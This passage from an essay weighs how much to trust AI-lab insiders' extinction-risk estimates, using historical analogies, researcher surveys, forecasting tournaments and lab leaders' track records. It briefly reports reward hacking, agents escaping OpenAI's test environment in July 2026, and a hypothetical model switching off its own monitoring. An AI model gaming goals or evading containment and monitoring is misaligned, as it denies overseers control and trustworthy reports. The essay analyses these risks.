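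The managers were probably sincere in thinking that housing was safe, because they put their own money into second homes near the peak. They may have bought partly because their bonuses had grown. But they spent no more cautiously relative to their income than the other groups did, and in 2007 and 2008 they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, especially if they had lost their jobs. They seem to have expected both the prices and the bonuses to last. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether any of them had bet against housing in other ways, though this was difficult to do at the time. The managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their purchases show what they thought about house prices generally, not about the riskiest loans.

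The managers' mistake may have been reasonable, since someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble. But an earlier draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. If that was more than luck, people outside finance who knew the property market had a better sense of the danger.

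The managers priced bundles of mortgages, and their products were safe only if house prices didn't fall across the whole country at once. According to anecdotes in Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*, prominent traders didn't believe such a nationwide fall could happen. AI researchers may be in a similar position, because they know a lot about the models they test and much less about how a superintelligence would behave.

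The managers' optimism fitted their financial interests, though, and a lab employee's warning about extinction is harder to explain by financial interest. The closer parallel is an employee who owns shares in a lab and thinks AI is safe. Even then, owning shares is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than owning a house was. A banker who foresaw the crash could have saved money by renting, but a researcher with a p(doom) of 50% could still keep their shares, because selling them gains little if nobody is left to spend the proceeds.

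### NASA's engineers and managers

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

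The shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011. Two ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the true risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, management's figure, the chance was about one in a million. NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after 1986, so the risk must have changed, but no plausible change would reconcile management's figure with two losses.

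Before the accident, the flight record gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it had a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and were almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000, so they favoured management's estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.

Feynman thought the managers had read far too much into those successes. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The O-rings were never meant to erode. On one flight the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the crack shows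 that the engineers have misunderstood something. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and an O-ring seal failed after the shuttle was launched.

Hindsight may have influenced the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident. But Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, reached a similar figure by counting past failures. Out of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The rate was perhaps 1 in 50 after allowing for early faults in new designs, and very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very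 close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

He couldn't tell whether the managers believed their figure either. They may have wanted to reassure the government so it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The shuttle is therefore a weaker example of sincere error than the bankers.

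It is a very good example of how much insiders can differ. People closest to the hardware did better than people closest to the budget, but the estimates for the shuttle's main engines complicate that lesson:

| Who estimated the risk from the main engines | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
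| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

Nobody worked more closely with the engines than Rocketdyne's engineers, and they estimated a far lower risk than the independent adviser did. The engines never destroyed a shuttle, which is some evidence against the adviser's higher estimate but can't show whether Rocketdyne's engineers or NASA's were right. Taken alone, the engine estimates would suggest that people saw more danger the less they had invested in the product.

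Marks says that concern at Anthropic generally rises with seniority, which is the opposite of what Feynman found. But OpenAI seems to have had a similar communication problem. The leaders handling a security problem there in July 2026 didn't know about the message board that one of their teams had noticed in late May. An outsider who asked OpenAI about its risks in June would have got a different answer depending on who answered.

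Lab staff also have to decide what a near miss means. When agents escape a test environment and do limited damage, one employee may take it as a warning that nobody understands the system, and another as proof that the company can cope. Feynman would have agreed with the first. However, Ullian could draw on a record of thousands of rocket flights, and no such record exists for superintelligence. The shuttle's faults also appeared gradually, whereas some researchers fear that a misaligned AI would hide its faults until it was too late to fix them.

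Feynman also found careful work at NASA. A separate team tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. He judged this work to be of the highest quality, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. NASA could therefore be realistic about one part of the shuttle while being deluded about another, even under the same pressure to launch.

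### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Most disputes about risk never end in a public disaster that shows who was right, but surveys can still show whether experts' opinions vary with their employer. Nancy Kraus (later Nancy Neil), Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published one such survey in 1992, which they summarise in *Intuitive Toxicology*. They surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Compared with toxicologists in universities and government, those who worked for industry thought chemicals were safer.

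One item said that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, put the same statement to 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, did so with 312 British ones. These are the shares who agreed:

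| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least in all three countries, but the gap between them and university toxicologists shrank from 27 points in the first survey to 16 and then 10 in the later ones.

In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell to 30% among the industry toxicologists but hardly changed among the academics. Since the industry toxicologists' trust in the tests fell when the result was bad news, they probably weren't judging the tests on their merits.

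Part of the drop has an innocent explanation. Most British toxicologists, wherever they worked, thought that animal studies overstate the danger to humans, because some chemicals cause cancer only at very high doses. That is a reason to doubt alarming results more than reassuring ones. It doesn't explain why toxicologists in industry doubted alarming results more than academics did, unless their experience had taught them something the academics had missed.

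Scientists' views of nuclear waste show a similar pattern. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state and local government tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after allowing for people's fields. A simple contrast between private profit and public service can't explain these differences, because government scientists were on both sides. The federal government was responsible for finding a site for the most dangerous waste, and that site would be in one of the states.

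The evidence above doesn't show whether jobs change scientists' views or scientists choose jobs that suit their views. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, expected both to matter, along with the influence of colleagues. They asked 872 scientists at four US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had long criticised nuclear programmes, whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. Among the laboratory scientists, 70% thought the effects were minimal below some threshold, compared with 48% of the Union's members. Union membership is not a paid job, so its members' views are unlikely to come from a salary, and people who already worried about nuclear technology were more likely to join.

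The toxicologists in industry and universities also differed in ways other than their employer. Those in industry had done more product testing, and those in universities more research. In Britain, women made up 38% of the university toxicologists who replied but 23% of those in industry, and women rated most risks higher than men did. Interviewing toxicology students before their first job, and again five years later, would help separate the causes. If those heading for industry were already less worried, selection would explain the gap. If the gap appeared later, the cause could be loyalty to an employer or better evidence seen in industry. Only better evidence would give an outsider a reason to prefer industry's view.

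Employers may influence scientists' beliefs about risk most where the evidence is weakest. Neil and colleagues call the bias they found "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Similarly, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values and ideologies affect their views of risk particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Superintelligence is beyond everyone's expertise. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it sells the technology and also attracts people who fear it. Its staff have something in common with both the scientists at the national laboratories and the members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, so we can't assume that working there makes people calmer about risk.

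Barke and colleagues also asked which theory of radiation the government should assume when it sets safety standards. About half of each group chose a more cautious theory than the one they thought most likely to be true, and fewer than 1% chose a less cautious one. A scientist's advice about a danger can therefore be more alarming than their belief without being dishonest. Similarly, a lab researcher's p(doom) of 10% may be their best estimate or the level of risk they think governments should prepare for.

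### The biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

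In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger, and that a few experiments were too risky to do. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years.

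The feared epidemics never happened. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* commonly used in laboratories was very unlikely to spread among people. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that this infected the mice far less effectively than the virus itself did. Biologists have since done a great many experiments with recombinant DNA, and doctors now treat diabetes with insulin made by altered bacteria.

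Watson soon turned against the restrictions he had helped to start. The lack of harm doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken, because the reassuring experiments came after the pause. In 1974 nobody had tested whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect an animal, and bacteria can multiply after they escape. Delaying some experiments for several months was a minor loss compared with even a small chance of starting an epidemic. If the evidence in 1974 supported a 1% chance of serious harm, someone who said 1% was accurate even though no harm came.

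The biologists could probably have judged the risk better with the evidence they had. Most of those who raised the alarm studied molecules rather than epidemics, and experts on infectious disease already knew that turning a weak laboratory bacterium into a successful germ would be hard. Asking those experts earlier might have lowered the estimates of the risk. AI researchers have a similar gap in their knowledge, since they are not usually experts on the armies and governments that an AI would have to overcome.

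The pause also went against the scientists' own interests. Careers in biology depend on publishing first, and Berg and his colleagues asked for limits on a technique that could win them prizes. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, yet the harm they feared didn't happen. Some of them hoped that self-regulation would keep politicians from stepping in, but that motive alone is unlikely to have led them to stop experiments that nobody outside the field had noticed.

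The most obvious difference between the AI companies and the biologists is that the companies have kept going. The biologists were a small community, mainly in universities, and could pause for months without losing billions of dollars. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted the US government's help just to make a slowdown possible. The biologists could also test their fear directly on mice, under strict containment. AI labs can test whether a model deceives its users or escapes from a restricted environment, but they have no safe way to build a superintelligence and see whether it kills people.

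### Why these cases can't set a discount

People remember these cases partly because of how they ended. Suppose insiders in 100 industries say their work is safe, and those in 95 are right. The other five industries have disasters, which commissions and economists then study. A reader who knew only those five cases would conclude that reassurance from insiders is worthless, although it was correct 95% of the time. To measure how often insiders are wrong, a researcher would have to choose the industries before looking at the outcomes, and include false alarms that most people have forgotten.

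The bankers and NASA's managers underestimated the risks, and the scientists who worked for industry and the national laboratories tended to see less risk than their peers did. The biologists leaned towards seeing more danger. Each of the first three groups was reassuring people about its own work, so their record applies best to lab staff who say AI is safe, rather than to AI labs as a whole. It gives much less reason to raise Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, since he is already warning people about his employer's product.

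Asilomar looks like a better comparison for Hubinger, because the biologists were also warning about their own field before anything had gone wrong. Their alarm proved false, but that doesn't mean his estimate is too high, since one case can't show how often able and sincere scientists raise false alarms. The biologists changed their minds within a few years, once experiments gave them reason to. Lab staff who overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction may have to wait much longer for evidence that could correct them.

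## How insiders' estimates and forecasts compare with those of other groups

University researchers and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, have also estimated the risk from AI. The researchers read the same papers as lab staff, and the superforecasters have considered the same arguments. If these groups gave much lower figures, an outsider would have some reason to think that working at a lab raises people's estimates, or that people with higher estimates are more likely to work at one. Nobody can check the extinction estimates yet, but many of these people also predicted what AI would be able to do by 2024, 2025 or 2026, and we can now check those predictions.

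### The probabilities AI researchers give

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in 2024 and posted it in September 2026. Alexander cites it against the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. Over half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance. This may not be an increase, since one wording had already produced 51% in 2023.

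The individual answers behind these averages varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that answers to one version of the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is numerically similar to these figures but considerably more alarming, because he meant the death of every human within ten years. All three versions of the survey question counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Two set no date, and the third allowed 100 years. So a researcher who answered 10% might put the chance of Hubinger's outcome at 1%.

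### The survey in which 3% put extinction first

A second large survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

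Grace asked for the probability of extinction, and O'Donovan asked people to pick one worry out of many. Every researcher in O'Donovan's survey could therefore have put the chance of extinction at 10%, even though only 3% named it as their greatest worry, because the rest could have worried more about something else.

The 3% also counts only existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but it is about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

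The two results are compatible but a little surprising together, because someone who took a 10% chance of everyone dying at face value would probably rank it above fake news. Researchers may think the danger is far off, feel that they can do nothing about it, or not really believe the number they gave. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes academic colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

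O'Donovan's respondents were also optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks and only 9% saying the risks were larger. Someone could believe this and still see a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe, if they expected the other outcomes to be very good.

### Loaded questions and missing respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions asked respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.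 Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

The complaint about assumptions is fair for some of the survey, but not for the three extinction questions, because respondents who thought such a machine was impossible could answer 0%. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings, and that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She defends the survey on the narrower ground that it disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI was worried.

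The wording of a question can change estimates by far more than the gap between 5% and 10%. In one experiment that Grace discusses, people first read examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then had to give their own estimates as "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. Grace replies that this has happened only once, as far as she knows, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe. If these changes can move estimates that far, many people can't have had a firm estimate to begin with.

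Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of response bias. If worried researchers are more likely to reply than others, the survey will overstate how worried the field is. In the 2024 survey, roughly half of those who answered gave at least 10%. If researchers that worried were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share among those invited would be about a third. For the true share to be as low as 10%, they would have to be nine times as likely to reply. With an overall response rate of 15%, as in 2023, about 75% of worried researchers and 8% of the rest would have to reply.

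Such a lopsided response is unlikely, because AI Impacts paid people to take part and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They probably didn't take the survey out of fear of AI, yet their median was also 5%.

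That last result makes the survey harder to dismiss as biased, but it also makes the 5% weaker evidence of the actual risk. If people who have barely considered the question give the same typical answer as everyone else, 5% may just be what people say when something seems unlikely but they can't rule it out.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. They emailed 99,516 researchers and report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the survey. Their final data come from about 4% of the people they contacted. They did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

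The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme example of self-selection. Before the event, the organisers asked them an adapted version of Grace's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event on AI risk tend to be worried about it, and safety-minded labs recruit from a similar group.

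### What the experts had not heard of

AI experts may not know the arguments for AI catastrophe. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running, because those aims help with almost any goal. This is one of the basic reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence to be dangerous. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence.

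Low concern about AI risk could be either a result or a cause of unfamiliarity with the arguments. Some sceptical academics might worry more if they did the reading, as defenders of the labs can argue, but sceptics also tend to stop reading about the subject. Their unfamiliarity doesn't show that the arguments are right, just as a theology isn't proved right because most atheists couldn't explain its finer points. Separating the two explanations would require teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of unconcerned researchers and seeing whether their risk estimates rose.

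The result shows that a survey of academics mostly records the impressions of technically able people who haven't studied this particular argument. Safety researchers at the labs have studied it, so their estimates draw on knowledge that most academics lack. But anyone can study the argument from public sources, so this knowledge isn't inside information.

### How little anyone has asked lab staff

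None of these surveys shows what lab employees as a group believe. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median estimate from industry respondents was at least 5%, as it was for those from universities, but "industry" includes every company that publishes AI research, and most of those companies don't build frontier models. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. If frontier lab staff are unusually frightened, as Coxon and Marks describe, they differ from the rest of their industry.

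Other studies include very few insiders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rank AI's dangers over several rounds, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from labs and universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth in AI abilities. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two groups, but both were so small that inviting a few different people could have changed the result.

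Academics may also be more cautious for reasons largely unrelated to today's evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces their reluctance to speculate to the "AI winters", periods when funding and reputations collapsed because researchers had promised too much. Someone trained in that culture could see the same results as a lab employee and be much less willing to extrapolate from them.

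The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, developed an anonymous questionnaire with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff have, how companies evaluate those concerns and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gave no results in June 2026. AIWI lists no question about the probability of catastrophe and doesn't plan to compare companies. The results therefore wouldn't show whether Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's, though they might show how many people at the labs are afraid to speak.

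So the public evidence about staff opinion still consists of the July petition, some interviews and the statements of individuals. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also gives at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But nobody knows whether the typical lab employee would say 1%, 5% or 20%. If the answer is 5%, lab staff agree with the typical academic in Grace's 2023 survey, and there is no difference to explain by private information or selection.

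### The forecasting tournament

The best-known comparison between experts and forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They individually estimated the chances of various disasters, then worked in teams drawn from their own group, and then in mixed teams where the two groups could argue.

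The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The two groups argued for months, but the gap hardly narrowed.

Superforecasters are good at predicting elections, wars and prices, but most of those questions concern the next year or two, and similar events have usually happened before. Their skill at those questions is therefore not enough reason to treat their estimate here as neutral. The experts weren't neutral either, since the institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. One participant also complained of low effort, and recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by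 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

In 2025 the institute went back to the tournament's short-term questions, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests. Both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they had given to results as good as the ones AI achieved:

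| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had considered this almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but still put the odds at more than ten to one against.

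Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but only if the four results were independent. They weren't, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that explains all four. If the four rows amount to a single test, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

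It is a much weaker reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The institute also found no relationship between how well individuals had done on these questions and how high they put the risk of extinction. An outsider therefore can't settle the disagreement by following the best short-term forecasters, because they were split like everyone else.

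The institute later set up a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Within about a year, AI had produced solutions to two of them. According to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was announced in September 2026. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

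The event's early arrival doesn't refute the panel's 60% forecast for 2040, and in one sense the panel was right. But spreading that 60% evenly over the fifteen years gives only about a 4% chance of the event happening by the end of 2026. The panel's published median pools all its experts, so it doesn't show whether any who worked at labs came closer.

Grace's respondents made similar mistakes. In 2022 they estimated that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT, they moved the date to 2047. They also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents could do both long before the end of 2026.

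### How lab leaders' predictions turned out

Lab leaders seldom attach a probability to a prediction, but some have at least attached a date. These five were prominent, and their deadlines have passed or nearly passed:

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | Wrong. In early 2026 the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people find manageable |
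| Amodei, October 2024 | AI better than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 | Right about mathematics, unsettled elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within six months and nearly all of it within twelve | Too early. In June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic itself |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026 | Right |
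| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own account |

Five predictions that people happen to remember can't establish a success rate. A fair test would need a list of every dated prediction, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Some of the predictions are also worded too cautiously to be proved wrong. If no such AI had appeared by 2026, Amodei could have pointed out that he said only that it "could" appear by then.

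OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its research intern goal, according to a headline listed beside 杨's Chinese news report *AI面临失控？*. But this successful prediction was partly a plan, because OpenAI set the goal, decided how much money and computing power to spend on it, and judged whether the result counted. The same will be true of its next target, a fully automated AI researcher in under two years. Success with such targets doesn't show that predictions about safety will be accurate, because nobody can announce a date for solving alignment and then reach it just by spending enough.

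Even so, the leaders and the forecasters seem to have erred in opposite directions. Amodei's prediction about code was early by months, or perhaps by a year or two for the world as a whole. The researchers and superforecasters expected some of the same abilities years or decades later than they arrived. In a period of very fast progress, the people who expected it were closer to the truth. Serazio would point out that these companies also raise money by promising rapid progress. That is a good reason to doubt such a promise beforehand, but not after it has proved correct.

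Someone who has predicted faster progress than others expected on every question since 2020 has done well, whether or not they understood why AI was improving. If progress slowed for five years, the same habit would make their forecasts wrong. Lab leaders' views also don't represent those of all their staff, some of whom, like Stephanie Chan of Google, expected slower progress than they saw.

Insiders have done worse at predicting what AI would change outside the laboratory. In 2016 Hinton, then working at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton was fairly accurate about the software but misjudged the job, which also includes talking to doctors, performing procedures and taking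 responsibility for mistakes. Amodei's claim about code went wrong in a similar way, because it depended on how quickly millions of programmers changed their habits as well as on what Claude could do.

### Why being right about abilities proves less about extinction

A good forecasting record makes someone more credible on questions like the ones they got right. When lab leaders say that a much more capable model is a year away, outsiders should now take them more seriously than they would have in 2022. That added credibility is relevant to the first step in the argument that AI could cause extinction, which is that somebody builds AI far more capable than people. The later steps depend much more on systems that don't exist yet and on the world outside the labs, where insiders have a poorer record.

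People who agree that AI is advancing rapidly disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, yet he has compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman expected rapid progress and said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Kokotajlo, who gives about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, has one of the better forecasting records in the field. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, he predicted a boom in chatbots and systems that would work through long tasks in many steps. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so he can't have relied on what he saw there. An outsider who picked an expert by their record of predicting AI abilities could end up with almost any p(doom).

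The superforecasters in the tournament underestimated AI's progress, so perhaps their estimate was only 0.38% because they doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence this century. If they gave that first step a 50% chance, making it certain would double their estimate to 0.76%. This correction alone would raise their estimate to the experts' 3% only if they had given the first step a chance of about 13%. If they thought superintelligence was more likely than that, disagreement about the later steps must account for the rest of the gap.

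The steps partly depend on each other, though. If AI improves faster than expected, researchers have less time to learn how to align it and governments have less time to prepare. A forecaster who badly underestimated the speed of progress should probably raise their estimate that alignment will fail, but nobody can tell from the test scores by how much.

Safety researchers have had some success with predictions about alignment. Amodei, Christiano and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that AI systems would find unintended ways to score well on the goals their designers set, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers have since seen this often. In July 2026, agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, which is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because internet access helps with almost any task. These cases give researchers who dismissed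 both ideas as science fiction good reason to reconsider.

These correct predictions deserve more weight than a correct guess about a mathematics medal, because they are about AI systems doing what their makers didn't want. But people caught and stopped those systems. Many sceptics also accept that such failures will be common, and expect engineers to fix them one at a time, as they do with other software. A prediction can help settle the disagreement only if the two sides would give it clearly different odds. One example is the prediction that the known fixes for reward hacking will keep working as models become more capable. Few people at the labs have published probabilities, with dates, for predictions like this.

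## What outside observers and lab leaders should discount and trust

Few lab employees publish dated forecasts, so an outsider reading a warning usually has only the statement and a few facts about the person who made it. Those facts can still help the outsider guess how likely that person would have been to give the same warning if the danger were small.

| What to ask | The statement is stronger evidence if | It is weaker evidence if |
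|---|---|---|
| Did the belief come before the job? | The speaker changed their mind at the lab | The speaker thought the same before joining |
| Is it an observation or an argument? | The speaker saw something outsiders couldn't | The speaker is repeating a published argument |
| Which way do the speaker's interests point? | Being believed would cost them something | Being believed would help their pay, career or standing |
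| Did others reach it separately? | People with different data and training agree | The people who agree are colleagues who read the same essays |
| Does the speaker have a record? | They have made correct, dated predictions on similar questions | Their successes were on other kinds of question |

One answer can outweigh the rest, so it would be a mistake to score a statement by adding the answers up. For example, an employee with a large shareholding and a lifelong fear of AI might report that a model switched off its own monitoring last Tuesday. If the logs confirm this, the shares and the fear are no longer reasons to doubt the report.

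The questions also work better on single sentences than on whole statements, much as American judges have to assess each remark in a confession separately. Coxon's thread, for example, described what senior colleagues admit in private, which he was well placed to observe, but it also made a forecast for the end of the decade, for which he had no obvious advantage.

If someone held a belief before taking the job, the salary can't have caused it. But an outsider who already knew about the belief learns almost nothing from hearing it again.

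### Three statements and a 5% prior

The outsider in the earlier examples starts by assigning a 5% probability to living in a high-risk world. A statement's likelihood ratio determines how far it should move that probability. The ratios below are again illustrative.

| What the outsider learns | Chance in a high-risk world | Chance in a low-risk world | Likelihood ratio | The 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
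| A long-time believer repeats a 10% estimate | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| A former sceptic becomes worried after using an unreleased model | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% |
| An insider reports a serious failure that nobody has confirmed | 92% | 28% | 3.3 | 15% |
| Outsiders confirm that the failure happened | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |

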